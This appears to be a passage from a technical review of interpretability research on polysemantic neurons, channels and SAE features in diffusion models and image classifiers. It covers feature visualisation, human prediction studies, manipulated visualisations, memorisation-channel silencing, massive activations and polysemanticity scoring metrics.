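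Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, ran into that second difficulty when they optimised short texts to excite SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The starting text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and texts they optimised in parallel often ended at very different activations. Their method therefore keeps three groups of candidates, so that a strong text in one group can't displace those in the others. It reached higher activations than earlier methods, which shows that the search improved but not that people understood the features better.

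### Do the images help people predict a unit's behaviour?

As Olah and colleagues argued, the main advantage of optimised images should be that they separate what causes an activation from details that merely accompany the cause. Cardoso and colleagues make the same argument for text, where a feature's top examples may share both a topic and a language. They add that methods based on correlation can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

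If people can see these causes in optimised images, the images should help them predict a unit's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that excited a unit of the classifier Inception V1 very strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more. One photograph came from the top of the unit's ranking and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

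In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% after seeing photographs. They answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing. Photographs also helped more than optimised images in a second experiment with 23 participants, where experts did no better than laypeople. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs.

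Participants can do well at this task without knowing what causes a unit to respond. If a unit responds only to fur but its top photographs all show fur on grass, a participant can pick the right new photograph by looking for grass. This might be why photographs helped participants more than optimised images did, since photographs show the accompanying details as well as the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which such details help less. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants were asked to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so they had to judge which part of the picture mattered.

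Fifty people were tested with each kind of reference image. They were right 68% of the time with optimised images, 66–67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference image. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

The photographs thus lost their advantage, as we would expect if it had come from accompanying details, but the optimised images did no better than the photographs. Optimised images may still contain the causes in a form that people can't read. The test was also fairly coarse, since all the squares were the same size and could cover only part of a cause. Even so, the usual argument for optimised images implies a clear benefit that the experiment didn't find.

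Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether units are easier to understand in larger or newer classifiers. They used the earlier task, with two different photographs, to test 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than Inception V1, the smallest and oldest. Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs and less often with optimised images.

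They repeated the task for two of the models with less extreme photographs, beginning with ones near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Participants did hardly better than guessing when they had optimised images as references. This matters for polysemantic units, whose weaker concepts may appear mainly in photographs that activate the unit strongly but not maximally. An optimised image for such a unit could show the strongest concept accurately but provide almost no information about the others.

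None of these experiments compared polysemantic units with monosemantic ones, and none tested an attention channel. The 2023 experiment included two vision transformers, but the researchers tested only their feed-forward layers. They also didn't use a published method for optimising images in such models, because they found one of its steps hard to justify. The scores therefore don't measure how well people would do with LVO's images.

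### When a network treats optimised images differently

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's optimised image can be completely unrelated to its response to photographs. They altered image classifiers so that the units responded to photographs almost exactly as before but produced optimised images the researchers had chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. In one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, they made all 512 units produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy.

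These manipulations work because optimised images are easy to tell apart from photographs at every stage of optimisation, starting with the initial noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish the two, and it was right 99.5% of the time. A network can therefore behave one way on photographs and another during gradient ascent.

Later manipulations are harder to detect. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, changed the optimised images through further training alone, without adding parts that an inspector could find. In small networks they could make the optimised image match a chosen picture almost perfectly, but in larger ones it took on only some of the picture's features. They also propose a way to recover a unit's true meaning. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks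 on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, found ways to manipulate both optimised images and dataset examples, so comparing the two is not a complete safeguard.

There is no reason to suspect that anyone has manipulated Stable Diffusion like this, but the experiments prove that an optimised image can completely misrepresent what a unit normally does.

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for such a difference in an unaltered Inception V1. They optimised images for its output units, each of which represents a known class. A good image for the "cat" unit should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity between these activations in each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0.

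For roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizza were. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since an optimised image may have unusual colours and textures. But the low scores continued into layers that other researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, where a difference is harder to dismiss as harmless. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

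*SALVE* follows that advice for the SAE features of an image classifier. For one feature, the ascent produced shapes with the texture of golf balls. A heatmap for a photograph of a golf ball showed the same feature responding to the ball.

Researchers could adapt the similarity check to LVO by comparing how earlier layers of the U-Net respond to channel 25's optimised latents, pictures of animals and pictures of towers, using the same time-step and noise for all three. If the optimised latents were no closer to the animals than the towers were, the fur and noses in those latents would be poor evidence of how the channel responds during ordinary generation. The LVO study didn't include this check, so we don't know how LVO would perform on it.

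### What the best image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what can be predicted from optimised images. They consider someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the two images that produce them, and who wants to predict the activation for any other image. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is wrong by at most half the range. If the only other thing this person knows is that a neural network computes the activation, no strategy can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any strategy guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

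Suppose one channel's activation reaches 4 for fur and 0 for brickwork, while a mixed channel's reaches 4 for fur and 3.9 for brickwork. The image that activates each channel most may be the same patch of fur, so we can't tell from the image which channel it came from.

Stronger assumptions about the unit help little. The result still holds if we know that its activation is piecewise linear, or that it only rises as the inputs rise. We get full guarantees only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a linear function of one variable. If we know that the activation changes slowly enough between similar images, we can at least tell whether it will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

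The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that optimised images usually mislead. People who scored 82% with them were clearly learning something. A similar argument would apply to any finite set of photographs, because an unrestricted function could do anything on images outside the set.

The result for linear units depends on which images we allow. Geirhos and colleagues let each input number vary independently between 0 and 1. The best image for a linear unit then sets every number to 0 or 1, which reveals only the sign of each weight. If images must instead have a fixed length, as in the blend example, the best image reveals the relative size of every weight. A computer could recover the unit's whole function from that image and the highest and lowest activations, although a person looking at the image would see only fur mixed with brickwork.

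The general result doesn't depend on the kind of network. Once we fix the time-step, prompt and noise, a channel in Stable Diffusion is also a function of the network's input, so the same limits apply. Each further time-step gives a new function with its own best image.

### A test with a known mixture

The human experiments would be harder to run on a diffusion model. Participants would have to predict a channel's response at a particular time-step, when noise may hide details visible in the finished picture. A simpler first step would be to see what LVO produces for a unit we know is mixed.

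Researchers could make such a unit by adding the directions of two SAE features that LVO already shows clearly, such as roses and cables, and then optimise images for the sum with the same settings they used for each feature. Roses superimposed on cables would mean that LVO blends concepts as the first formula predicts. If some seeds gave roses and others gave cables, the second formula would fit better, and it would be worth using several starts or a diversity term. If the result were noise, mixing could explain the noisy images of many raw channels, although they could have other causes.

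Repeating this for many pairs of features would show how often LVO reveals both concepts, one, or neither. Cardoso and colleagues have already optimised texts for two SAE features at once in a language model, to show how flexible their method is. The LVO study optimised images only for single channels and features.

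## What happens when neurons and channels are silenced, amplified or transplanted

Dataset examples and optimised images show what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects the picture. A channel's activation could rise wherever there is fur even if no later layer uses it. To measure a unit's effect, researchers change its value while the model generates a picture. They set the value to zero, multiply it or replace it with one copied from another generation, then compare the result with the picture the model produces without the change.

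Some of these interventions seem to reveal specialised units. Zeroing a small set of weights can make Stable Diffusion draw one particular cat, and silencing a single value channel can stop it from copying a training picture. Zeroing a few other channels ruins every picture. These results don't establish whether a unit is polysemantic, because a unit can affect one picture or all of them whether or not it mixes unrelated concepts.

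### What a mixed unit would do to a picture

A feed-forward neuron with value $a$ at an image position adds $a\,u$ to the signal there, where $u$ is the fixed vector of its 1,280 outgoing weights. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars therefore adds a multiple of the same $u$ in both cases, and later layers can distinguish the cases only because other units have different values.

Amplifying a neuron that responds to both cats and cars may not produce either one. It could make a vague shape more cat-like in one picture and more car-like in another. Silencing the neuron should be more informative, since this should change pictures of cats and cars more than pictures of trees. But a researcher who silences it only in pictures of cats will mistake it for a neuron that responds only to cats.

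Two very different effects can also come from one meaning. Surkov and colleagues weakened and strengthened SAE features in up.0.1, a block of SDXL Turbo that mainly affects colour and texture. The two changes often had opposite effects, such as light and shadow for one feature and blue and orange for another. Blue and orange are probably two ends of one scale here, rather than separate concepts. Raw channels and GEGLU neurons can take negative values too, so their opposite effects may also come from a single meaning.

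A missing effect can be the fault of the procedure, especially when the sampler combines a run with the prompt and a run without it. If $c$ and $n$ are the two noise estimates and $g$ is the guidance strength, the sampler uses

$$n + g\,(c - n)$$

Suppose an intervention shifts an estimate by $\delta$. Applying it to both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$. Applying it only to the run with the prompt shifts the result by $g\delta$, where $g$ is the guidance strength. Also applying the opposite change to the other run shifts the result by $(2g-1)\delta$. When $g = 7.5$, the last two shifts are $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues saw this pattern with a tiger-texture feature in the SDXL base model. Adding the feature to both runs produced no visible stripes, even at twice the strength that worked with the other two methods. So the lack of recognisable structure when Szokalski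 and Modrzejewski steered channel 25 is weak evidence about what the channel does.

The effect of an intervention also depends on when in denoising it happens. In SDXL, interventions that started later preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1 took effect later than features from down.2.1, a block that mainly affects composition. Intervening at the wrong stage could therefore miss a unit's main role.

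Finally, zero is not always a neutral value. If a channel is about 5 in most pictures and 6 where there is fur, setting it to zero at the fur changes it six times as much as removing the fur would. The picture may then change for reasons unrelated to fur. Setting the channel to 5 instead would remove only the increase associated with fur.

### Turning a bunny into a pig

Surkov and colleagues created a benchmark, RIEBench, to compare the effects of SAE features and neurons in SDXL Turbo. Each test starts with two pictures that the model generates from the same noise and from prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cute little bunny with big eyes and a cute little pig with big eyes. The aim in this example is to make the bunny more like the pig by moving a limited number of units from one generation to the other.

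A segmentation program first outlines the animal in each picture. The researchers average each feature's activation inside the outline, over positions and time-steps, and divide it by the total for all features. The score for feature $\rho$ is the difference between its shares in the two pictures:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

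If a feature for snouts makes up 10% of the total activation in the pig and 2% in the bunny, its score is 0.08. If a feature for big eyes makes up 5% in each, its score is zero and the program leaves it alone. The model then generates the bunny again, while the program adds the highest-scoring features where the pig was and subtracts the lowest-scoring ones inside the bunny's outline.

RIEBench takes its prompts from PIEBench, an existing collection of image edits. It covers nine kinds of edit: adding, deleting or changing an object; changing its content, pose, colour or material; and changing the background or the style. Surkov and colleagues checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand and kept the 296 where both pictures and outlines were correct, between 20 and 47 per kind.

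They scored each result with two automatic measures, one estimating how far the new picture departs from the original and the other how well it matches the edited prompt. By varying the number of units and the strength of the change, they could compare how well the methods matched the edited prompt for a given departure from the original. A method that produces a pig only by redrawing the whole scene does badly on this comparison.

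Each block has 5,120 SAE features and 51,200 feed-forward neurons. Because neurons in different layers have different ranges, the researchers rescaled them before ranking them by absolute difference. The SAE features did better than the neurons in every category except deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture.

This is what we would expect if neurons are more mixed than SAE features. Moving a neuron that responds to both pigs and brickwork could add some brickwork, which would take the picture further from the original without making it more like a pig. But there are at least two other explanations. An SAE feature's direction goes straight into the block's output, while a change to a neuron in the first of the block's ten layers must pass through the other nine, which can distort it. SAE training also represents most of each vector with at most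 160 features. Neurons have no such limit, so a concept could be spread over many neurons that each represent one small part of it.

A third method used no separate units. It copied the block's whole update vector inside the pig's outline and subtracted the bunny's. Surkov and colleagues call this simple method "highly effective", and at full strength the SAE results approached it as the researchers moved more features. Good edits therefore don't require monosemantic units, but SAE features make it possible to move only part of the vector.

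RIEBench also moves units in groups, so it can't show that any particular neuron is polysemantic. The unwanted effects of several mixed neurons might cancel out. The benchmark didn't test raw output channels. Adding a test that moves the 160 highest-scoring of the 1,280 channels would remove one of the two alternative explanations, because those channels and the SAE features enter the signal at the same point.

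### Weights that produce a particular subject

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, reported sets of "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, each for one subject, such as a particular cat. These neurons are single weights in the matrices that compute keys and values, not units with activations. Zeroing a subject's set makes the model draw that subject instead of suppressing it.

The method starts from a few photographs of the subject, typically three to five, and a made-up word to stand for it in prompts. A loss $L$ measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs from that word, with a second term that protects its ability to draw other things of the same kind. Multiplying one weight $\theta$ by a factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1 changes the loss by approximately

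$$-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

If $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive, shrinking the weight should help the model draw the subject. The method adds up this quantity at several values of the weight between its original size and zero, and selects the weight if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Zeroing the selected weights worked about as well as training them to the best values. The subject's outline appeared in the attention map for the made-up word, and then the subject appeared in the picture. The sets of weights selected for two subjects had little overlap. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the sets for a cat and a wooden pot together, the model could draw both in one picture.

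These results don't show that the weights represented the cat beforehand. The model may never have seen that cat, and the method chooses the weights by how much zeroing them helps to reproduce its photographs. This is a form of training in which each weight can only stay as it is or become zero. The cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 have about 19 million key and value weights, more than enough to fit five photographs. Low overlap between two such sets shows that the model can learn the two subjects through mostly different weights, which is useful for customising it but is weak evidence of how it stores ordinary concepts.

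A different selection rule gave much more overlap. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) aimed to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 new subjects one after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. The "neurons" they selected were also single key and value weights. As they tried more prompts, about 53% of the selected weights remained common to all the prompts. They took these to be general weights that serve image generation as a whole, and excluded them before training the rest on a new subject.

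It would be easy to conclude that half of the weights are polysemantic, but the scoring rule makes a large overlap likely. It multiplies the size of the weight by the size of the prompt coordinate that the weight acts on:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|c_j\|$$

The first factor is the same for every prompt. If the second factor were also the same, the rule would select the same weights for every prompt, regardless of how those weights affected the picture. The 53% therefore partly reflects which weights are large. Liu and colleagues used a rule based on the photographs of a subject, so their low overlap doesn't contradict the high overlap that Liao and colleagues found. Neither figure measures how many concepts a channel responds to.

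### Silencing the channels behind memorised pictures

Better evidence for specialised units comes from pictures a model has memorised. Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nearly the same training picture from any starting noise. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the value layers of cross-attention. They use "neurons" for what this report calls value channels.

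The NeMo method first measures how each channel normally responds to prompts that don't trigger a memorised picture. For a memorised prompt, it selects channels whose values are more than five standard deviations from normal and silences them. To check the result, it compares the first noise estimates from ten random seeds, which are unusually similar when the model is about to copy a picture. If they are still too similar, NeMo lowers the cut-off and adds the strongest channels in each layer until the similarity falls below a set level. It then switches the channels back on one at a time and drops those that don't matter from the selection.

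For pictures that the model copied almost exactly, the median number of channels left was four. In 28 cases it was one. Silencing these channels had a large effect, while silencing the same number of random channels in the same layers had almost none:

| Channels silenced | Similarity to the training picture | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Random value channels | 0.80 | 0.32 |
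| Channels found by NeMo | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Prompts that reproduced only the general arrangement of a training picture needed more channels, with a median of 21. For about a third of these prompts, NeMo selected 50 or more.

It is surprising that a single channel can be enough. As explained earlier, one can rotate the value channels within a head without changing the pictures, so the training objective gives little reason to expect a signal to lie on one channel. Each of the eight heads in the first cross-attention layer has 40 value channels. If the signal behind a memorised picture were spread evenly over one head's channels, silencing one of them would shorten the signal by only about 1%. The 28 cases suggest that training sometimes concentrates a signal on one value channel, perhaps because of the optimiser. However, memorised pictures are an extreme case, often resulting from many copies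 of the same picture in the training data, and ordinary concepts may be much more spread out.

Some channels each affected several memorised pictures. Channel 25 in the first value layer (unrelated to channel 25 of up.1.1) affected several prompts about people. Channel 221 affected several podcast covers according to the main text, although a caption in the appendix describes its prompts as depicting people. Together, channels 25 and 221 accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies. Two channels in the third value layer affected several prompts for iPhone cases.

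These channels could be polysemantic, or they could respond to something their prompts share, such as the standard wording of a product listing. Silencing the channels can't distinguish these possibilities, but dataset examples could. A cross-attention value channel depends only on the prompt, so researchers could rank millions of captions by their effect on channel 221 without generating any images. If the top captions covered subjects as different as podcasts, tractors and wedding cakes, the channel would probably be polysemantic.

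Hintersdorf and colleagues also silenced up to 750 memorisation channels and found no significant loss of quality in pictures from ordinary captions. The quality measures compare whole collections of pictures, so they could miss anything these channels do besides triggering memorised pictures. If a channel also helped to draw accordions, for example, silencing it would hardly affect the scores.

### From single channels to attention heads

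The axes within a head are nearly arbitrary, so a whole head is a better-defined object than one of its value channels. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared each head's attention weights with and without the prompt. Memorised prompts changed the attention weights of a few heads in the first four cross-attention layers much more than those of the others. For ordinary prompts, the differences between heads were smaller.

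They then weakened or silenced three heads in each of those layers. Copying fell greatly when they silenced the three heads that the prompt affected most, moderately when they silenced three random heads, and hardly at all when they silenced the three least affected heads. In a milder version, they removed only the part of a head's output that the prompt had added. Doing this for the top three heads in the first four layers lowered the average similarity to the training pictures from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing it in the other twelve layers lowered the similarity only to 0.22 and harmed the match with the prompt far more.

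The heads contained 61.4% of the value channels that NeMo had selected, and 77.1% in the first four layers. Each layer's channels are divided equally among eight heads, so three heads chosen at random would contain 37.5% on average. The overlap in the first four layers is therefore about twice what chance would produce, assuming that Lian and colleagues used their standard setting of three heads for this comparison. This supports NeMo's choice of region but not its finding that single channels matter, because rotating the value channels within each head would spread a signal on one channel over many without changing the head results.

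In the same study, Lian and colleagues applied the milder version to 500 ordinary prompts. It removed the prompt's contribution from 12 of the 32 heads in the first four layers, yet neither the pictures' match to the prompt nor their overall quality changed noticeably. Those heads presumably do something for ordinary pictures, and the rest of the network can make up for their loss. The lack of side effects when NeMo silences a few channels therefore doesn't show that those channels have only one job.

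### One picture, many patterns of activity

In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all five NeMo researchers, challenged the idea that a memorised picture has a fixed location in the network. They showed that very different activations can lead to the same picture. Activations in the value layers varied about as much across inputs that all produced one memorised picture as they did across prompts for different memorised pictures. The weights that NeMo and a second method selected also depended on which input they examined. Silencing the channels found for the original prompt therefore stops that prompt from producing the picture, but other inputs can still produce it.

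Some of this variation is unavoidable in cross-attention, where each value channel is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the text input, so different inputs generally produce different values. But Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar variation in the self-attention and residual layers, where the activations also depend on the image. Adjusting all the model's weights removed memorised pictures much more reliably than silencing a selected few, which also suggests the pictures are not stored in a few places.

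NeMo's comparison with random channels still stands, because certain channels do trigger the copy for a given prompt. NeMo had already noted that other parts of the network might then do the copying. The later work rules out the stronger reading, that the selected channels contain the picture. The same objection can be raised against Lian and colleagues' finding about heads, since their method selects heads separately for each prompt.

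We can't assume that the channels whose silencing removes a concept are the only ones that represent it. Others may also represent it but make no difference for the prompt tested, and the channels identified this way may have other roles that appear only with other prompts.

### Massive activations in diffusion transformers

A few channels in diffusion transformers, such as channels 154 and 1446 in FLUX, have massive activations, which are consistently far larger than those of other channels across images. These channels are tied to the time-step-dependent scaling that gives diffusion transformers a privileged basis, and researchers disagree about what they do. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* describes two earlier views and proposes a third.

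On the first view, massive activations are outliers that carry little spatial detail and interfere when researchers use a model's activations to match parts of different pictures, such as the left ears of two cats. Suppose a vector has 3,072 channels, two of which are always 100, while the rest are around 1 in size and vary from position to position. The two constant channels contribute 20,000 of the vector's squared length of about 23,070, so any two positions have a cosine similarity of about 0.87, even if their other 3,070 channels are unrelated.

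The second view is that massive activations help produce local detail. Disturbing them impaired fine details but left the picture's overall content largely intact. The third view is that they carry much of the prompt's meaning. The paper offers three kinds of evidence for this.

In the first intervention, zeroing, the researchers ranked each layer's channels by the absolute value of their average over all positions, then set the top channels to zero in every layer and at every time-step. They tested five models (Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 and three versions of FLUX). Picture quality and agreement with the prompt fell sharply, whereas zeroing the same number of bottom-ranked channels had only a limited effect. In models that process text and image positions separately, zeroing the top channels on the text or image side reduced agreement with the prompt by a similar amount, but zeroing them on the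 image side harmed picture quality more.

This shows that the network depends on the top channels, but not that they carry meaning. The ranking makes the comparison uneven, because zeroing a channel that averages 100 is a much bigger change than zeroing one that averages almost nothing. Normalisation then spreads the effect to the other channels. In the example above, the next layer divides every channel by the standard deviation of the values, which is about 2.7. Zeroing the two massive channels reduces the standard deviation to about 1, so all the other channels are 2.7 times their usual size after normalisation. The picture could therefore collapse even if the massive channels were the same for every prompt.

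The second kind of evidence is the overlap with the subject's outline in FLUX.2-klein, mentioned earlier. The researchers took 12 channels of a layer and clustered the image positions into two groups, using only those 12 values at each position. They labelled the group with the higher activations as the subject and averaged its overlap with the outline over pictures from 1,600 prompts. The overlap was about 0.5 for the massive channels at the best layer, 0.2 for the lowest-ranked channels, and in between for 12 random channels.

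An overlap of 0.2 may be no better than guessing, since a random half of the frame would have that overlap with a subject that fills a quarter of it. The result for the top channels counts against the view that they are mere outliers, because a constant channel couldn't outline anything. But an outline locates the subject without identifying it, and could be the same for a cat and a teapot.

Transplants test more directly whether the channels carry meaning. The model generates two pictures from the same noise but different prompts. The researchers then repeat one generation, the target, while replacing the values of its 12 selected channels with those from the other, the source. They do this at a chosen set of layers throughout denoising, and on the image side only inside the source subject's outline. The resulting pictures shifted towards the source prompt while keeping much of the target's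 content, and they looked like coherent new scenes rather than blends of the two pictures. The same method, using values from a reference picture, could put a particular subject into new scenes without training.

Transplants avoid the main problem with zeroing. If a channel's value were about 100 in both pictures, replacing one with the other would hardly change anything, so the shift must come from differences between the two generations. At least some of the selected channels therefore carry information that depends on the prompt.

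Two details make it harder to attribute this information to the fixed massive channels. First, the researchers also replaced the selected channels at the text positions, so some of the source prompt's meaning may have entered there. Second, they selected the top 12 channels separately for each picture and layer. Channels 154 and 1446 could be selected every time because of their large constant values, while the meaning comes from channels selected only for certain pictures. Transplanting the fixed channels alone, and only at the image positions, would show how much they contribute.

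### Importance without polysemanticity

Zeroing a channel can ruin pictures of cats, cars and castles alike even if the channel isn't polysemantic. Polysemantic units respond strongly to some concepts and not to others. A channel that has a value of 100 everywhere in every picture doesn't distinguish between concepts, so it represents none of them, but later layers may rely on it as they would on a constant built into their own weights.

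A channel can also vary and still have a single role that is necessary in every picture, like the channel described earlier that follows the main subject, whatever it is. Silencing such a channel might make any subject merge with its surroundings, but it would still be monosemantic.

Massive channels may well be polysemantic too, but their large constant value could hide it. Suppose a channel's value is 100 in most pictures and 104 where there is fur or brickwork. Zeroing the channel removes both the constant and the small differences, and the damage from losing the constant would probably hide any effect on fur or brickwork.

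Fixing the channel at its average over many pictures would distinguish a polysemantic channel from one with a general role. If nothing changed, the channel would contribute little beyond its average value. If every subject lost its outline, the channel would probably have a general role in separating subject from background. If fur and brickwork got worse but trees, water and faces stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the channel is polysemantic.

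## Scores for how mixed a neuron or channel is

A person can look through the top images of a few channels, but one attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,280 channels, and two people may disagree about what they see. Researchers have automated the judgement in two ways. The first uses a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) to describe a unit's top images, then checks how well the description fits. The second measures how far those images fall into separate groups. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, by Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, used the first approach on FLUX.1. The papers on the second approach tested it mainly on image classifiers and other vision networks, and none applied it to attention channels in a diffusion model.

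### Describing and judging units in FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues compared three kinds of unit in layer 18, about halfway through the model by parameter count. The first were the features of an SAE trained on the residual stream. The SAE had 64,000 features, about 21 per channel, and allowed 64 to be active at a position. The second came from inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which builds a dictionary from recorded activation vectors instead of learning directions. It adds a vector whenever the existing dictionary reconstructs that vector poorly. The third were the layer's feed-forward neurons, the baseline.

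For each unit, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash received the top images with the unit's activation painted over them in blue. It described the highlighted part of each image, then a pattern common to all of them. The same model then received one highlighted image at a time and rated from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted. Its instructions were to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low ratings.

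In histograms of the scores for each method, SAE features and ITDA entries scored about equally well, and the feed-forward neurons generally scored lower. But a few neurons had extremely high scores. They fired on connected regions of the picture with a fixed meaning, and the researchers think they probably influence what the model draws. The overall result agrees with RIEBench, where moving SAE features gave better edits than moving neurons.

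These scores don't measure polysemanticity directly. If half of a unit's top images show cats and half show cars, the description "cats" fits only half of them, but "cats or cars" fits them all and could give the unit a perfect score. A monosemantic unit can also score badly if its pattern is hard to describe, such as the diagonal composition that Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute to SAE feature 9984.

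The test used only the strongest examples, so it missed weaker concepts. If the judge saw no other images, even a description like "part of an object" would fit nearly everything it was shown, and the instruction about vagueness would be the main protection. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that their pipeline may pick up on simple properties such as colour. ITDA entries and SAE features had similar scores, but the researchers noticed a clear difference by eye. ITDA entries mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often captured objects such as hats and faces.

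All the recordings came from images generated in a single step, where the network's input is pure noise, so the scores don't show how the same units behave later in denoising. The study also didn't score raw channels of the residual stream. It found that most of the stream's variance lay in a few dimensions that align with individual channels, possibly the massive activations discussed earlier, so a fair test of raw channels would have to treat those dimensions separately.

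### Measuring how far a unit's top images diverge

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, score polysemanticity itself. They collect the images that most activate a unit and crop each to the part that mattered for the activation. A network such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, then turns each crop into a vector called an embedding. Crops with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. About 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average.

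The first score, clarity, is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of the $n$ embeddings:

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

For the second, a clustering program divides the embeddings into groups. If $s_1, \dots, s_h$ are the sums of the embeddings in each group, the polysemanticity score is

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - I_{\text{clarity}}(s_1, \dots, s_h)$$

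Dreyer and colleagues always use two groups, which reduces the score to $1 - \cos(s_1, s_2)$. Suppose a unit's top images are 15 dogs and 15 cats, with a similarity of 0.8 between two images of the same animal and 0.7 between a dog and a cat. These values are invented for illustration. The similarity of the two sums is then

$$\cos(s_1, s_2) = \frac{15 \times 0.7}{1 + 14 \times 0.8} \approx 0.86$$

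and the unit scores 0.14. If the images are 15 butterflies and 15 buildings, with a similarity of only 0.4 between the groups, the same calculation gives 0.49 and the unit scores 0.51.

With the same invented values, we can also see what happens to units that mix more than two concepts:

| The 30 top images | Clarity | Polysemanticity with two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 0.75 | 0.14 |
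| Butterflies and buildings | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Three unrelated subjects, ten images each | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Thirty unrelated subjects | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Clarity falls steadily as a unit responds to more subjects, but polysemanticity also falls once there are more than two. Two large random assortments have similar averages, so a unit with no discernible pattern gets a lower polysemanticity score than one that responds to dogs and cats. A low polysemanticity score therefore means little unless clarity is high.

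Dreyer and colleagues point out a weakness of clarity, which is that it is low for very abstract concepts, whose examples look unrelated at first glance. They also tried measuring how much clearer each group is than the whole set, but this did worse in their user study.

The score would probably be low for channel 25, whose top images are dogs, cats and bears. But the score wouldn't show whether the channel is polysemantic, because it would only replace our judgement that these animals are related with CLIP's measure of their similarity.

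### Grouping images by how they excited the unit

Two images may look alike and still excite a unit through different channels in the preceding layer. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE* (2024), grouped images by those routes. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron and estimated how much each unit $i$ in the preceding layer had contributed to its activation $A_k$:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

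Each image thus gets a list of contributions, and a clustering program sorts the lists into two groups. Without changing the network, the method treats each group as a separate "virtual" neuron and assigns any new image to the group whose average list is closest to the image's own.

To check the groups, they compared distances between the CLIP embeddings of images in the same group with distances between those in different groups. In three ResNet image classifiers, grouping images by contributions separated them better than grouping by the layer's activations, and almost as well as grouping by embeddings from DINOv2, a separate vision network. Activations were less useful because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its images also contained boats or aeroplanes, which changed the layer's activations and were irrelevant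 to the neuron's response.

Most of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 looked fairly monosemantic. Splitting the images into two groups made a larger difference for a few hundred neurons. Among the neurons that *PURE* separated well, one responded to printed letters and orcas, and another responded to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

Hesse and colleagues used the same idea to change the network itself. For the channel that fires for digital clocks and cauliflower, they built two new channels and removed from each the connections that mainly served the other concept. A third channel subtracts whatever the first two both contain, so the three together give exactly the original value. Across all the channels that Hesse and colleagues split this way, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −9% on images of the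 other. The second had 125% and −21%.

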